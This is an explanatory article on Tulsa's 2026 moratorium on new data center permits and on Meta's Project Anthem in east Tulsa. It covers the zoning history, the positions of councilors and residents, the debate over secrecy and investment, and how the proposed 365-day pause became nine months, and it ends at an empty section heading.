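# Tulsa's 2026 data center moratorium and Project Anthem

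## Project Anthem and Tulsa's data center rules before March 2026

In March 2026, while Meta's Project Anthem was already under construction in east Tulsa, Oklahoma, city councilor Laura Bellis proposed a 365-day halt to building permits for new data centers. On March 25 the council unanimously adopted a shorter moratorium, which was to end by December 31, 2026. It exempted both phases of Project Anthem, according to the local television report *Tulsa city councilors pump brakes on new centers for 2026* (KJRH). By early December the council was likely to extend the moratorium into 2027. *Tulsa councilors likely to pass data center moratorium extension* (Potter, 2026) had reported on November 19 that Tulsa was about to follow neighboring Broken Arrow, which extended its own ban that week. *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* (Tomlinson, 2026) reported that councilors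 expected to finish new zoning and planning rules by March 31, 2027.

### The project and its owner

A data center is a building that houses computers for storing data and running software, along with their cooling, power and network equipment. Tulsa had several before Project Anthem. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted in 2024 that a company called TierPoint ran a number of them in the city. In February 2026, KJRH's *Council directs Tulsa planning office to re-evaluate data center zoning* counted only one large data center inside the city limits, a Hewlett-Packard site on the far north side near Owasso.

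"Hyperscale" is the industry's word for a very large data center that serves a cloud or AI company, but there is no agreed threshold in square feet. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The economics of data centers*, a fact sheet for towns facing such proposals, describes large data centers as often 10,000 square feet or more. Tulsa's planning office, which writes the city's zoning proposals, suggested in 2026 that "large" should begin at 100,000 square feet. Project Anthem will exceed both figures, with more than 2 million square feet of floor space.

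Floor area is only a rough guide to a data center's impact. The Tulsa Flyer (2026), a local news outlet, pointed out in August that a small data center packed with AI servers can use more energy and give off more heat than a warehouse ten times its size. Councilor Anthony Archie told the Flyer that smaller data centers operate all around Tulsa and that he did not want to get rid of them. He was concerned about hyperscale ones, which he said affect the city's resources much more.

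Phase 1 of Project Anthem occupies about 340 acres in far east Tulsa, south and west of the corner of East 11th Street and the Creek Turnpike. Its 2 million square feet would cover about 14 percent of that land if built on a single story. The site is part of Fair Oaks, a 2,000-acre industrial park that city leaders first envisioned more than twenty years ago, and Meta is the park's first anchor tenant. In April 2024 the city's director of economic incentives, Spencer Mitchell, told councilors that the company would have to spend at least $800 million. Two years later the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Meta Breaks Ground on New $1 Billion Data Center in Tulsa* put the investment at more than $1 billion. Meta plans to finish in 2028. In March 2026 the developer withdrew its rezoning request for a possible Phase 2 on about 375 acres to the west.

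For most of this time, the public did not know whose project it was. Bryan (2024), in *Tulsa City Council Discuss Potential Tax Incentive For New Data Center*, described the company as "still unidentified" when the council discussed the incentive in April 2024. The City of Tulsa's (2024) agenda item for the tax agreement named the developer as Atmoss, LLC. Data Center Dynamics reported a guess by the newspaper *Tulsa World* that Meta was behind the project, because the sum matched Meta's other projects. In June 2025, Public Radio Tulsa's *Two data centers in the works for Tulsa area* reported that there was still no official word on who would run the site.

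Meta confirmed its ownership of Project Anthem on April 21, 2026, at a closed-door event downtown with Governor Kevin Stitt. About a dozen protesters stood outside. The state called the event a groundbreaking, but Public Radio Tulsa's *Meta confirms it's behind Project Anthem data center in east Tulsa* (2026) noted that construction of Phase 1 had begun earlier in the year. Meta said the center would support artificial intelligence. It is the company's first data center in Oklahoma and, according to the Commerce Department, its 32nd worldwide.

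The announcement came 27 days after the moratorium vote. The council had already rezoned the land, granted a tax incentive and exempted the project from the moratorium before Meta publicly acknowledged owning the project. Christian Bengel, the councilor for the area, had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Meta, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026), which suggests that he knew the company's identity before his constituents did. When protesters accused him of selling them out, Bengel replied that nobody could plead ignorance because every media outlet had covered the project. That is a fair answer about the project from April 2024 onward, but not about the company's name. It is also less convincing about the earlier vote that opened the land to a data center, which attracted little notice.

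### Zoning and building "by right"

Cities divide their land into zones and list the uses each zone permits. A landowner who wants some other use has to ask for a rezoning. In Tulsa, the Tulsa Metropolitan Area Planning Commission (TMAPC, or the planning commission) hears the request and makes a recommendation, and then the city council decides.

If the existing zone already permits the use, the owner can build "by right". The owner still needs building permits, but there is no rezoning vote at which the council could refuse the project. Other uses can also be allowed by right. In December 2023, for example, the council changed the code to allow in-home daycares by right in residential areas. Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2023) gives the purpose as letting roughly 64 licensed homes keep operating and easing a childcare shortage.

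Light industrial (IL) land is for industry meant to have little or no effect beyond its own site. Tulsa permitted data centers there, and Bellis told KJRH that they could therefore be built by right in many parts of the city. In early March 2026, councilors reviewed the zoning maps and saw how close some of that land was to established neighborhoods. Lori Decter Wright asked what say the city would have if a data center company bought a parcel of it. Maranon reported her own answer in *Tulsa leaders consider pause on new data centers*: "if it's zoned IL, I don't think we do."

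### How Phase 1 won approval

Phase 1 needed a rezoning because its land was zoned agricultural. Applicant Lou Reynolds asked the city to rezone the land, owned by Fair Oaks Ranch, LLC, to light industrial in case Z-7745. The planning commission voted 9-0-0 to recommend approval, according to the City of Tulsa (2023) agenda record. A council committee took up the case on December 6, 2023, and it was on the full council's agenda on December 13 and December 20. Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2024) for August 2024 confirms that the council adopted the rezoning on December 20.

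Residents tend to date the approval of Project Anthem to 2024. Nancy Moran told KJRH in February 2026 that the public outcry dated from "2024 when the city approved Project Anthem". She may have been referring to a vote on the project's tax incentive. In April 2024 the planning commission unanimously recommended a project plan for the incentive. The council held a first public hearing on April 17, according to Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2024) for that date, and a second on May 1. It passed the ordinance that same evening, according to Tulsa City Council's *Council Recap* (2024), exempting the project from 85 percent of its property tax for 25 years.

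The city's public materials help explain why the earlier vote escaped notice. The agenda item for the rezoning listed a case number, location, applicant and landowner but did not mention a data center. The council's published highlights for December 2023 covered the daycare rule, new water meters and a resolution to make Tulsa an "Elder-Friendly" city, but left out the rezoning. A resident who relied on those summaries would have first learned of Project Anthem in April 2024, when it had a name, two public hearings and television coverage.

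By then the council had settled land use, and the hearings were about the incentive. The city's economic development staff told councilors that the company would probably build elsewhere without it. If they were right, a refusal in May 2024 could have ended the project, though the land would have stayed light industrial and open to another buyer. Their warning is hard to assess because their job was to attract the investment, and outsiders had little means of checking it while the company was unidentified.

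### One definition for every size

The zoning code did not define data centers when the council rezoned the Phase 1 land. On August 7, 2024, the council voted for a proposal to add a definition. Its recap linked the proposal to Project Anthem and to the "concerns and questions" that had followed the rezoning. The August vote most likely only started the process, because the finished ordinance, ZCA-31, went to a committee on October 16 and to the full council on October 30 and November 6, 2024 (City of Tulsa, 2024). The council adopted it on November 6, more than ten months after the rezoning.

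ZCA-31 mainly added "Data Center" to the code's industrial uses, under "Low-Impact Manufacturing and Industry". It also adjusted the code's provisions on parking and wireless towers to suit data centers, and amended design rules for land near the river.

The definition is broad, covering any facility that houses and operates computer systems "and associated components". Those components may include storage and telecommunications systems, cooling, power supplies, equipment for transforming and distributing electricity on site, private communication towers, and security devices. The definition does not mention floor area or how much electricity or water a facility may draw. A server building the size of a house and a campus of 2 million square feet therefore fell into the same category.

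Low-impact uses are those that, in normal operation, cause no noticeable noise, smoke, particulate matter, odor or vibration off site. A small data center could plausibly meet this definition, but a large one might not, because industrial cooling systems hum constantly. The definition also leaves out the water and electricity a site draws from shared systems, so a data center could use a great deal of both and still count as low-impact.

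### The council reopens the question

Tulsa's council has nine members, one for each district. Bellis represents District 4 and wrote the moratorium proposal. Bengel represents District 6, which contains the Project Anthem site. Phil Lakin, of District 8, asked on the day of the moratorium vote whether 90 days might be enough, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Other members relevant to this account are Decter Wright (District 7), Jackie Dutton (District 3) and Archie (District 2). Bellis, Bengel, Lakin and Decter Wright were on the council when it passed Project Anthem's tax incentive in spring 2024. Archie joined later, and Jeannie Cue held the District 2 seat when the council rezoned the land.

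Early in 2026 Bellis asked the planning office to re-examine how the code treats data centers. She told a local reporter that she first took notice when she learned of a request to change the city's noise ordinance. Susan Miller of the planning office made the case for a review in a memo to councilors dated February 11, 2026. *City Council initiation of zoning code amendments regarding data centers* (Miller, 2026) explains that the 2024 classification was "based on knowledge of data centers at the time". Tulsa's data centers had historically been smaller, Miller wrote, and had not produced the effects that people now associate with large new ones. She left the decision to the council, explaining that starting the amendment process would give her office time to study the full range of possible off-site effects and judge whether the category was right.

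This account of what went wrong in 2024 is incomplete. By November of that year, the council had rezoned 340 acres for a data center and approved an incentive for an $800 million project, and it took up the definition partly because of that project. The city knew a big data center was coming but lacked independent knowledge of how one would operate. Planning officials were franker about this at the council meeting than Miller was in writing. They said "we really didn't know enough" about the first big data center. They had worried about noise at the time and had received assurances that there would be no off-site impacts.

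The council voted unanimously that day to start the review. Orr reported in *Tulsa City Council initiates reevaluation of data center zoning as industry expands* that the research would take 120 days, which would have ended it around June 11. Neither Miller's memo nor Tulsa City Council's *City Council Recap* (2026) includes this deadline, and Bellis told KJRH only that the first stages could take months. According to KJRH, the review could lead to data centers being reclassified from low-impact to moderate-impact industry. Any amendment would have to go to the planning commission and then back to the council.

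Bengel supported the study but warned against "knee-jerk reactions" and said the city should not keep changing the requirements for projects already built. Bellis answered that the review was about research and future policy and would not immediately change existing projects.

The February 11 vote did not change any rules. Until the council adopted an amendment, a data center of any size still counted as low-impact, and a company that owned light industrial land could apply for a permit to build one by right. Developers who expected stricter rules by the summer had a reason to apply before then. Bellis said she was already looking into whether the city could legally stop construction of new data centers while the planning office did its work.

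## The neighbors and councilors who wanted a long pause

### Living beside Phase 1

Bob Townsend lives across the street from Phase 1. He bought his property in May 2025, knowing the city had already approved a data center there. In March 2026 he told KJRH that he did not want to stand in the way of progress, but wanted things to slow down long enough for people to learn how data centers would affect their finances and water over the long term. He would not support a second one "within a mile range" of his home, and Phase 2 would have been just west of Phase 1.

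Townsend therefore favored a pause, but the final moratorium exempted Phase 2. He got what he wanted, at least for the time being, when the developer withdrew its rezoning request.

Many other homeowners in the neighborhood told KJRH that they opposed the data center but did not want to speak on camera. The station did not report how many there were or why they objected. Townsend appears to be the only person living beside the site who has spoken on the record, and he talked about the future, not about noise, dust or traffic from construction. In *TMAPC delays decision on controversial 375-acre 'Project Anthem' expansion*, Orr presents a comment by Cheyenna Morgan as the view of families across the street, but Morgan lives about three miles away, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Buchanan Dowling, an electrical engineer, told the Flyer that an expansion would be "hell" for the handful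 of people nearby because of loud noise and generators, but that was a prediction about Phase 2.

Neighbors of other data centers in the region have said much more. *'Buy us out!'* (Ford, 2026) reported in October that people living beside a Google campus in Muskogee County felt construction had ruined their peace. Only a county road separates the nearly 420-acre site from a row of homes. Near Owasso, a neighbor of another $1 billion data center, Project Clydesdale, told the Tulsa Flyer (2025) that the trees where people used to look for mushrooms were gone and the ground was "just dirt now". Townsend's street may be going through something similar, but nobody has documented it.

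### Morgan and the organized opposition

Morgan appears in most of the local coverage of opposition to Project Anthem. She has lived with her son in Rolling Hills, a neighborhood of houses from the 1960s and 1970s, since 2018. She is a citizen of the United Keetoowah Band of Cherokees and a coordinator for Stop Data Colonialism, a coalition that campaigns against data centers. She ran for the District 6 council seat in 2020. When Project Clydesdale was first proposed, she emailed all nine Tulsa councilors to ask for a moratorium. That project broke ground in October 2025, so her request came months before Bellis drafted a moratorium.

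Stop Data Colonialism and two national Indigenous groups, Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network, had been holding town halls in Tulsa since August 2025. They held one in east Tulsa on March 12, 2026, at the request of Linda Allegro, a community organizer. Allegro told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that many residents on the east side, which has a large Hispanic population, were afraid to go out because of immigration enforcement and could not be expected to come downtown. The groups brought fact sheets in Spanish and offered an interpreter. Janeth Bernal, who lives in the area with her partner and three-month-old baby, knew little about the project when she came and was worried about the water her family drinks and showers in. Joseph Baker, a tech worker, already knew about the project and objected that it would take power from people and drive up costs.

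These people wanted different things. Townsend wanted time to learn. Joseph Bañuelos, who grew up in east Tulsa and attended one of Morgan's workshops, saw no benefit in the project. Jordan Harmon, a policy specialist at the Indigenous Environmental Network, wanted no hyperscale data centers anywhere. They could all support a moratorium, whether as a chance to study the question or as a first step toward a ban.

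Morgan supported the moratorium, arguing that one approval leads to another. She told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that developers were arriving quickly and that nothing prevented a company with an established site from asking to expand it. Little more than two years after the Phase 1 rezoning, Project Anthem's developer did ask for a second site, larger than the first. But the Phase 2 land was agricultural, so the expansion needed a council vote, and the developer gave up before one was held. Morgan's argument is stronger for land that is already light industrial, where the 2024 code let an owner add a second data center by right.

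She also objected to the timing of the hearings. The planning commission scheduled its hearing on Phase 2 for 1 p.m. on Wednesday, March 18. People took time off work and filled the room, then learned that the developer had asked for a postponement. The commission let those who had signed up speak about the delay but not about the project. Morgan called the request "a subversive bait-and-switch" and told KJRH that everyone would have to ask for time off again. The new hearing, on Wednesday, April 1, was also at 1 p.m.

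The developer's attorney, Lou Reynolds, said he needed the time to answer concerns in a city staff report. That is plausible, and there is no evidence that he meant to wear opponents down. The delay was still harder on the opponents than on him, since attending was part of his job. The developer withdrew the request before the second hearing, so the residents who came on March 18 apparently never got to argue the merits of Phase 2 before the commission.

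The campaign continued after the council adopted the moratorium. At the protest outside Meta's April 21 event, Morgan held a sign that read "Meta profits billions off destruction of our community", according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). In KJRH's *MIXED REACTIONS*, Harmon compared the company's community announcements to "bribes". Bellis and Dutton stood outside with the protesters, although Bellis had an invitation.

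Morgan later asked the council for a "cumulative impact ordinance". As she described it in KJRH's *AN IDEA*, the city would assess a development's socioeconomic effects together with those of other developments across Tulsa. She also wanted public hearings. Her proposal addresses a gap, because each rezoning case concerns one piece of land, while several data centers may draw on the same water and power.

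### Counting emails and speakers

The planning office received 51 emails about the Phase 2 rezoning, and 50 opposed it. Thirteen people signed up to speak at the March 18 hearing. A week later, 19 people spoke to the council in favor of the moratorium. One reason they gave, Ben Morgan reports in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*, was that data centers create few long-term jobs.

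These counts cannot show what Tulsa as a whole thinks, because the people in them chose to take part. If residents were evenly split on Phase 2, a count of 50 to 1 would mean that opponents were 50 times as likely as supporters to email the planning office. A difference that large is conceivable, because a person who expects a data center across the road has a strong reason to write, while someone who expects slightly better-funded city services has almost none. Campaigners also encourage people who agree with them to turn up, as is normal in politics, and this makes the speakers even less like a random sample.

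The counts also cannot be added together, because the same person could have sent an email, attended on March 18 and spoken on March 25. Some of the 19 speakers came from outside Tulsa, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). KJRH identified Harmon only as a resident in its report on the March 18 hearing, though her work includes opposing such projects.

According to the emails, almost nobody wrote to the planning office in support of Phase 2. But in a zoning decision, the content of the objections should matter more than their number. One resident's well-founded complaint about noise would be a good reason to look at the rules again.

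### Bellis's case for a year

Bellis asked for a 365-day pause, arguing that the industry changes faster than a city can write rules for it. She told Maranon that companies are racing each other to build and that the United States is racing other countries. "We might never get a full picture" of data centers, she told KJRH on March 11, and she gave this as a reason to pause before more applications arrived.

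Without a moratorium, companies could still have built by right while the city waited. An unnecessary pause might have lost Tulsa some investment, but the council could have ended it at any time. If the city had not paused and the old rules had proved too weak, it could have been left with a large data center in the wrong place, likely for decades. This difference makes Bellis's case persuasive, though she did not put it in quite these terms.

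A year of study could achieve some of what Bellis wanted even if the full picture never arrives. She told The Frontier, an Oklahoma investigative newsroom, that she wanted the zoning code to define different types and sizes of data center, limit where hyperscale ones could go and require builders to reduce their effects on neighbors. The city can do most of this without predicting where the industry is heading. She also wanted to know how many data centers the region's water and power could support, which is harder and depends on forecasts. She hoped to learn more about that from a study the Cherokee Nation was already conducting. The Nation's government had set up its own data center task force, which had published its report by August.

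Judging by the city's record, a year seems to have been a realistic request. In 2024 the council took three months to add a single definition of data centers to the code. The 2026 review was far more ambitious, and it is expected to finish on March 31, 2027, six days after a 365-day moratorium adopted on March 25, 2026, would have ended. The work may not have needed a full year, though, since people often take as long as a deadline allows.

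Bellis also cited the council's experience with Project Anthem. She told the television station Fox 23 that councilors had limited information about the project's likely impact when they approved it, according to OK Energy Today's *Tale of 3 cities and data centers* (2026). "We were kind of flying a little bit blind," she said. The admission is useful because she was on the council when it passed the project's tax incentive. Her point about farmers is weaker. She told KJRH that some were turning down offers of 30 times the value of their land because the buyers wanted to build data centers, and that opposition crossed party lines and the urban-rural divide. That may show how strongly people feel, but farmers can refuse to sell for many reasons, and their refusals are little evidence of what a data center would do to Tulsa.

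She told The Frontier that a city can control land use and zoning but that state and federal policy would also have to change. Her stated aim was to reduce harm while "maximizing benefit" from the AI industry, and she was not asking for a ban.

### Dutton's case for an indefinite moratorium

Councilor Jackie Dutton of District 3 said at the March 25 committee meeting that she was completely opposed to data centers coming to the city, mainly because companies were placing them in underserved communities. She expected her own district and Vanessa Hall-Harper's in north Tulsa to suffer most. She told the 19 speakers that she would "support a moratorium indefinitely" if she could. She voted for the nine-month version, as every councilor did.

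Project Anthem is in neither of those districts, so Dutton's claim about her own constituents concerned projects that might come later. Others also thought the burden would fall on people with little political power. Bañuelos described east Tulsa as vulnerable, and Morgan told the council that data centers burden the communities around them. Dutton's claim needs a map of likely sites and figures on income to support it, but the coverage of her remarks includes neither. The map would be fairly easy to make because the code named the zones that allowed data centers.

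Dutton also said that the economic data did not support the idea that data centers raise revenue for the city as a whole, and that nobody knew how they would affect people living nearby. In March 2026 the city had projections for Project Anthem but no results, so her doubt was fair, although the lack of results did not prove that the project would fail.

The two arguments lead to different policies. If the problem is unproven revenue, a moratorium could end once a few years of tax receipts were available. Good receipts would not solve the problem of poorer districts bearing the burden while the whole city shares the income. For that, the city would have to build elsewhere or spend much of the money where the data centers are. Only the second argument supports a moratorium with no end date, and it depends on evidence about location that Dutton had not yet supplied.

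### The dispute over secrecy

Bellis, Dutton and the protesters all complained about how little the public could find out. Bengel and at least one other city official had signed non-disclosure agreements with the developers. Bellis told KJRH that Meta officials had repeatedly given councilors the runaround and that the company had not agreed to any public meetings beyond those with local organizations. Critics told Native News Online, whose report relies mostly on the protesters, that the developers had repeatedly turned down requests from residents and local leaders for public meetings.

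Meta replied that it tries to be a good neighbor and works with local partners on community needs. It pointed to its support for nonprofits and education, and to a website with construction updates and hiring information. The reply did not address the complaint about meetings. Morgan later sent a Meta official a list of questions, including whether the company would take financial responsibility if nearby homes lost value. Mummolo reports in *Tulsa resident wants more public input on rezoning for data centers* that Morgan had received no response two weeks later.

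Non-disclosure agreements are common in economic development. Claremore's city manager told The Frontier that the agreements let officials review a project while protecting proprietary information. Beale Infrastructure, a developer active elsewhere in Oklahoma, conceded that they can make it harder to talk to communities. A law professor who reviewed several of the Oklahoma agreements doubted they were enforceable.

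The agreements vary a good deal. According to details published by The Frontier, officials in Coweta had to keep even the existence of their agreements secret, while the Sand Springs agreement acknowledged the state's open records law. The Frontier did not publish Bengel's agreement, so it is unclear what he was forbidden to say.

Some evidence supports Bengel's reply that the project was widely reported. Townsend knew about the data center before he bought his property, and people at the March 18 hearing said they had been hearing about it since 2024. Bernal's experience shows that the news had not reached everyone, but that is hardly a councilor's fault.

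Reporters could not name the company behind Project Anthem. If residents had known it was Meta, they could have asked people living near the company's other data centers about noise, water and jobs before the council voted to exempt the project from the moratorium.

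## The councilors and backers who wanted a short pause and no change for Project Anthem

Maranon reported that when the council discussed a pause in early March, some members wanted to hear from more stakeholders first, but none opposed the idea outright. Bellis told KJRH after the March 11 meeting that not every colleague supported the pause. The disagreement was mostly about how long the pause should last and which projects it should cover.

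### Lakin's request for 90 days

At a March 25 committee meeting, Phil Lakin asked Bellis whether she could cut the pause to 90 days, with a possible extension if the work was unfinished. "365 seems like a lot," he told her. According to the Tulsa Flyer, he worried that a year-long pause could deter businesses that benefit from hyperscale data centers and that would help the city's economy. Ben Morgan reported that some councilors wanted a shorter timeline to avoid signaling that Tulsa was "closed for business."

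Lakin's proposal has an advantage even if no company would have been deterred. The council could have ended a year-long moratorium early or extended a 90-day one, so the plans differed in what would happen if the council did nothing. A year-long pause would have continued even if the planning office had finished or stalled, while a 90-day pause would have lapsed unless councilors voted to keep it. A moratorium suspends a right that landowners have under the existing code, so it is reasonable to expect those who want to prolong it to make their case again. A short deadline would also have kept pressure on staff to finish.

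However, 90 days was too short for the work. The pause would have ended on June 23, leaving the planning office only 12 days after its research phase was due to finish to write an amendment and take it through the planning commission and the council. By August the office had produced one report, and Tomlinson says councilors expect to finish the rules on March 31, 2027. On that schedule, a 90-day moratorium would have needed four 90-day extensions. Staff might have worked faster under a tighter deadline, but probably not fast enough to finish in 90 days. Repeated extensions could also worry investors more than a single long pause, because companies would have trouble planning if they didn't trust the end date.

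After the vote, Lakin told The Frontier that he had supported the moratorium "as a way to take time and get policy right". Like Bellis, he thought the zoning code needed fixing. He saw benefits in the investment, the property tax and the franchise fees the city collects on electricity use. He was concerned about water, power and closeness to homes.

He also pointed out that people use data centers every day for cloud storage, Google searches and AI, and he wanted the public to understand both the benefits and the downsides. Everyday use is a weak reason to build in Tulsa, since a data center in another state can handle Tulsans' searches. It works better as a point about fairness, because Tulsans who rely on data centers but refuse to live near one are asking another town to put up with it.

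### Projects already in the pipeline

Lakin told The Frontier that letting projects in the pipeline continue was an important consideration. The case for this is strong for Phase 1, because the council had rezoned the land and granted the incentive, and construction had begun. The company also had to pay for $25 million of improvements to roads, sewers and water lines. Stopping permits at that point would have penalized the company for relying on the council's decisions, and later investors would have had to allow for the same risk.

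Oklahoma City's council approved a rezoning request for a Beltline Energy project that predated the city's moratorium, according to KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026).

The case is weaker for Phase 2, because its land was still agricultural and the council had not promised to rezone it. But the exemption from a freeze on building permits gave the developer less than it might seem, since the council could still reject the rezoning.

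Christian Bengel had a similar concern for stable rules. Orr reported that Bengel warned in February against changing the requirements for finished projects. Project Anthem's developers had also sought changes, asking the city to amend its noise and nuisance ordinance, according to City Hall memos obtained by the Tulsa Flyer. Staff denied the request. A company that asks for looser rules after winning approval is in a poor position to complain when the city considers stricter ones, although Bengel was not defending that request.

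### Bengel's support for both the project and the moratorium

Bengel has backed Project Anthem since at least April 2024, when he told Bryan that the incentive "activates a portion of the City" that might not have developed otherwise. In August 2026 he told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that he supports hyperscale data centers. But he voted for the moratorium, explaining to the Tulsa Flyer in April that the city should avoid "opening the floodgates", especially given the ecological impacts.

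These positions are compatible, because the moratorium exempted the project in his district, held back future ones, and gave the city time for the discussion he had asked for. Before the March 11 meeting he told the Tulsa Flyer that he wanted "the right people at the table" and did not want to make a change for its own sake. He thought the city lacked expertise, and recalled telling officials "I don't even know what that means" when they proposed a noise limit in decibels.

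His views on the new rules are harder to reconcile. In March he told Maranon that data centers were "an animal all its own" and that the city should create a zoning code for them. By August he was skeptical of the planning office's suggestions, telling the Flyer that "you can't target a specific industry". But the zoning code he had called for would do that, as did the moratorium he voted for.

He may have meant that the city should define data centers without burdening them more than other industries. The suggested rules would have confined large ones to heavier industrial zones and kept them farther from homes. Or he may have changed his mind. He does not seem to have explained the difference publicly.

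His fairness argument would be stronger if he proposed regulating effects. A noise limit at the property line, for example, could apply equally to factories and data centers without restricting quiet ones. But the city might not discover a violation until the building was finished, when it would be much harder to fix.

Bengel also wanted to see Project Anthem's effects before the moratorium expired, which is a better argument for a long moratorium than for a short one. He was right that observations would be better than projections, but Meta does not plan to finish until 2028. Even if the moratorium runs until the end of March 2027, the city will have seen only construction. That might satisfy Bengel, who has said he wants more clarity about the construction process, but the city would still not know how noisy the finished center is. To learn that before writing new rules, it would have to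 pause for about two years or more, or let other companies build under the old rules in the meantime.

### Decter Wright's middle position

Lori Decter Wright hoped the pause would last less than 365 days but "at least the time experts need to inform us", she said in KJRH (2026). She described the council as business-friendly and said Tulsa needed to diversify its economy, but in "a smart, balanced way". At the afternoon committee meeting, she and Bengel supported a nine-month pause.

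Her position follows from the question she had raised earlier in March about light industrial land. If the city had no say over a data center there, it was risky to wait for better rules without a pause. A permanent stop would have conflicted with her wish for more industry. But she did not say how the council would know when the code was balanced, and experts can nearly always use more time. Without a test for that, her approach could lead to a pause as long as the one Lakin feared.

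### The backers' case for Project Anthem

The project's supporters made their fullest case at Meta's event on April 21. Governor Kevin Stitt said Meta could have built anywhere in the world and had chosen Oklahoma for its affordable, reliable energy. In the Oklahoma Department of Commerce announcement, he said the state produces more energy than it consumes. Gary Demasi, Meta's vice president of data center strategy, told KJRH in *META TO TULSA* that the company had spent a lot of time choosing a location and that energy supply was an important factor. Mayor Monroe Nichols did not attend, and his office gave the station no comment.

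PartnerTulsa, the city's economic development arm, was more interested in the land. In 2024 its executive director, Kian Kamas, told reporters that the planning commission's support for the incentive "paves the way for investment at the Fair Oaks Industrial Park", according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2026 Michelle Barnett, a senior vice president, thanked Meta for being "that catalytic project".

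Backers reason that a large first tenant brings roads and water lines to a site that lacks them and shows other companies that the site is viable. Phase 1 takes up only 17 percent of the park's 2,000 acres, which leaves plenty of room for others, but the announcement did not name a second tenant. If manufacturers with large workforces follow Meta, the project could benefit east Tulsa far more than its own permanent jobs would, but the argument is much weaker if the park attracts only more data centers or no one else.

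Erran Persley, Tulsa's director of economic development, said the project would bring development to an area that the city had long neglected (Rhett Morgan, 2026, *Meta makes splash in Tulsa*, written for the Tulsa Regional Chamber, the local business association). Dutton, by contrast, saw the condition of underserved parts of the city as a reason not to put data centers there. Persley's argument is persuasive only if current east Tulsa residents benefit from what gets built.

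Meta tried to show that they would. It promised grants for schools and nonprofits, and support for a training program with Tulsa Tech and Tulsa Community College. The program is supposed to produce more than 200 graduates a year, about twice the data center's permanent staff, so most would have to find work elsewhere.

Stitt also said that Meta was "paying their own way". He was referring to electricity and water, and the company has promised to cover the full cost of both. The phrase does not fit Meta's property tax, because the city has excused 85 percent of it.

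Neither the state's announcement nor the Chamber's article mentions the moratorium. In the reports on the March 25 vote from the Tulsa Flyer, KJRH and Ben Morgan, the warnings about deterrence came from councilors. The reports quote no developer or building trades union, although construction workers had an obvious interest in the outcome. Meta had little reason to object, because both phases of its project were exempt and the pause held back potential competitors.

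### Did the moratorium drive investment away?

Bellis's description of the industry supports Lakin's worry. If companies are racing each other to build, some will not wait nine months for Tulsa when another place will take them now. Muskogee County had recently approved two more Google data centers, and its general counsel told Maranon that they would add about $100 million in tax revenue for local services.

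Large data centers take years to plan. The council approved Project Anthem's tax incentive in May 2024, but construction did not begin until early 2026. Meta also planned its power supply with the local utility years before the center was due to open, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce. A company at an early stage could do much of its planning during a nine-month freeze on building permits. The freeze would mainly hurt a company that already had light industrial land and was ready to build.

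The clearest evidence of deterrence would be a company that had a site in Tulsa before March 25, dropped it because of the moratorium, and built somewhere without one. A fall in inquiries to PartnerTulsa would also be informative if inquiries did not fall in similar cities without a pause. Permit applications would reveal little because, according to the City of Tulsa agenda item for the 365-day draft, the city would not accept any, so a company that was waiting would look the same as one that had left.

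No company is known to have left Tulsa because of the moratorium. The closest case is the developer of Project Anthem, which gave up its rezoning request for Phase 2. Public Radio Tulsa attributed this to the moratorium without giving a source, although Phase 2 was exempt. OK Energy Today's *Tulsa delays data center rezoning decision* (2026) shows that before the council voted on the moratorium, city staff had recommended denying the request and the developer had asked for a delay. The staff recommendation is probably the better explanation. The unanimous vote may have added to the developer's doubts about winning approval, but Meta stayed in Tulsa and kept building Phase 1.

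In another possible case, Funderburk (2026) wrote in *Tulsa Area Raises Resistance to Oklahoma Data Centers* that the moratorium might affect a four-building data center that Beale Infrastructure planned to start in Tulsa that year, but he did not name the project. It could be Project Clydesdale, which the Tulsa Flyer links to Beale and which the moratorium did not affect. If it was a separate project, there seems to be no report that Beale abandoned it. Beale did withdraw a different proposal, Project Atlas, in March, but that project was in Coweta, about 25 miles from central Tulsa, and the withdrawal followed public opposition there.

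That no company is known to have left is only weak evidence that the moratorium did no harm. In February, KJRH's *A SECOND LOOK* described discussions of new data centers in Tulsa as "relatively limited", so there may have been few companies to lose. Any that were negotiating under non-disclosure agreements could have left without the public finding out.

The risk that Tulsa's moratorium would send companies to nearby cities fell as other cities adopted or extended their own pauses. Broken Arrow adopted a six-month moratorium in June, and *Moratorium banning data center construction in Broken Arrow extended another six months* (Potter, 2026) reports that its council voted unanimously in November to extend it. According to the City of Broken Arrow, its city manager had recommended acting while no data center proposals were pending. *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development*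 (Bennett-Steele, 2026) reports that Oklahoma City and Edmond extended their pauses into 2027. Muskogee County was still an option for a company put off by Tulsa's moratorium.

Extending Tulsa's moratorium would make it more likely to deter companies. A company that had kept its land and waited for December 31 would face another delay, and the new rules might prevent it from building on that site. If it then left, it would be hard to tell whether the pause or the rules had caused it to leave.

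## How 365 days became nine months: the ordinance and the vote

Bellis started looking into a moratorium in February, and by early March the council was discussing one openly. Maranon reported in *Tulsa leaders consider pause on new data centers as debate grows* that the moratorium could last from six months to a year. Bellis's draft was for the full year.

### First reading on March 11

On March 11, the draft went to the council's Urban and Economic Development Committee and to the full council for a first reading. At a first reading, a council introduces an ordinance and can discuss it, but votes at a later meeting. The Tulsa Flyer initially reported that councilors would vote that night, then corrected its story. The mistake is understandable because the agenda item, reprinted in OK Energy Today's *Tulsa city council asked to implement data center moratorium* (2026), began with stock wording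 about "possible approval, adoption, denial, amendment or revision", even though it appeared under the heading "Ordinances – First Reading".

The supporting documents were a fact sheet on Project Anthem, a data center map and an article about tax breaks for data centers in Georgia. A freeze on building permits would not affect tax breaks, so the article's inclusion suggests the debate already went beyond land use.

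Bellis told KJRH that she welcomed public input before the vote on March 25. The two-week wait gave residents time to organize, but it also gave notice to any company that owned light industrial land and wanted to apply for a permit under the old rules. There are no reports that any company did so.

The draft also had an emergency clause, which lets an ordinance take effect immediately instead of after a waiting period. Cities can use such clauses even when there is no disaster. Oklahoma City used one for its own moratorium in April to make the ordinance "immediately effective", according to a memo by its city manager (Freeman, 2026). Immediate effect matters more for a moratorium than for most ordinances, because a waiting period would encourage companies to file before the freeze began.

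### What the ordinance stopped

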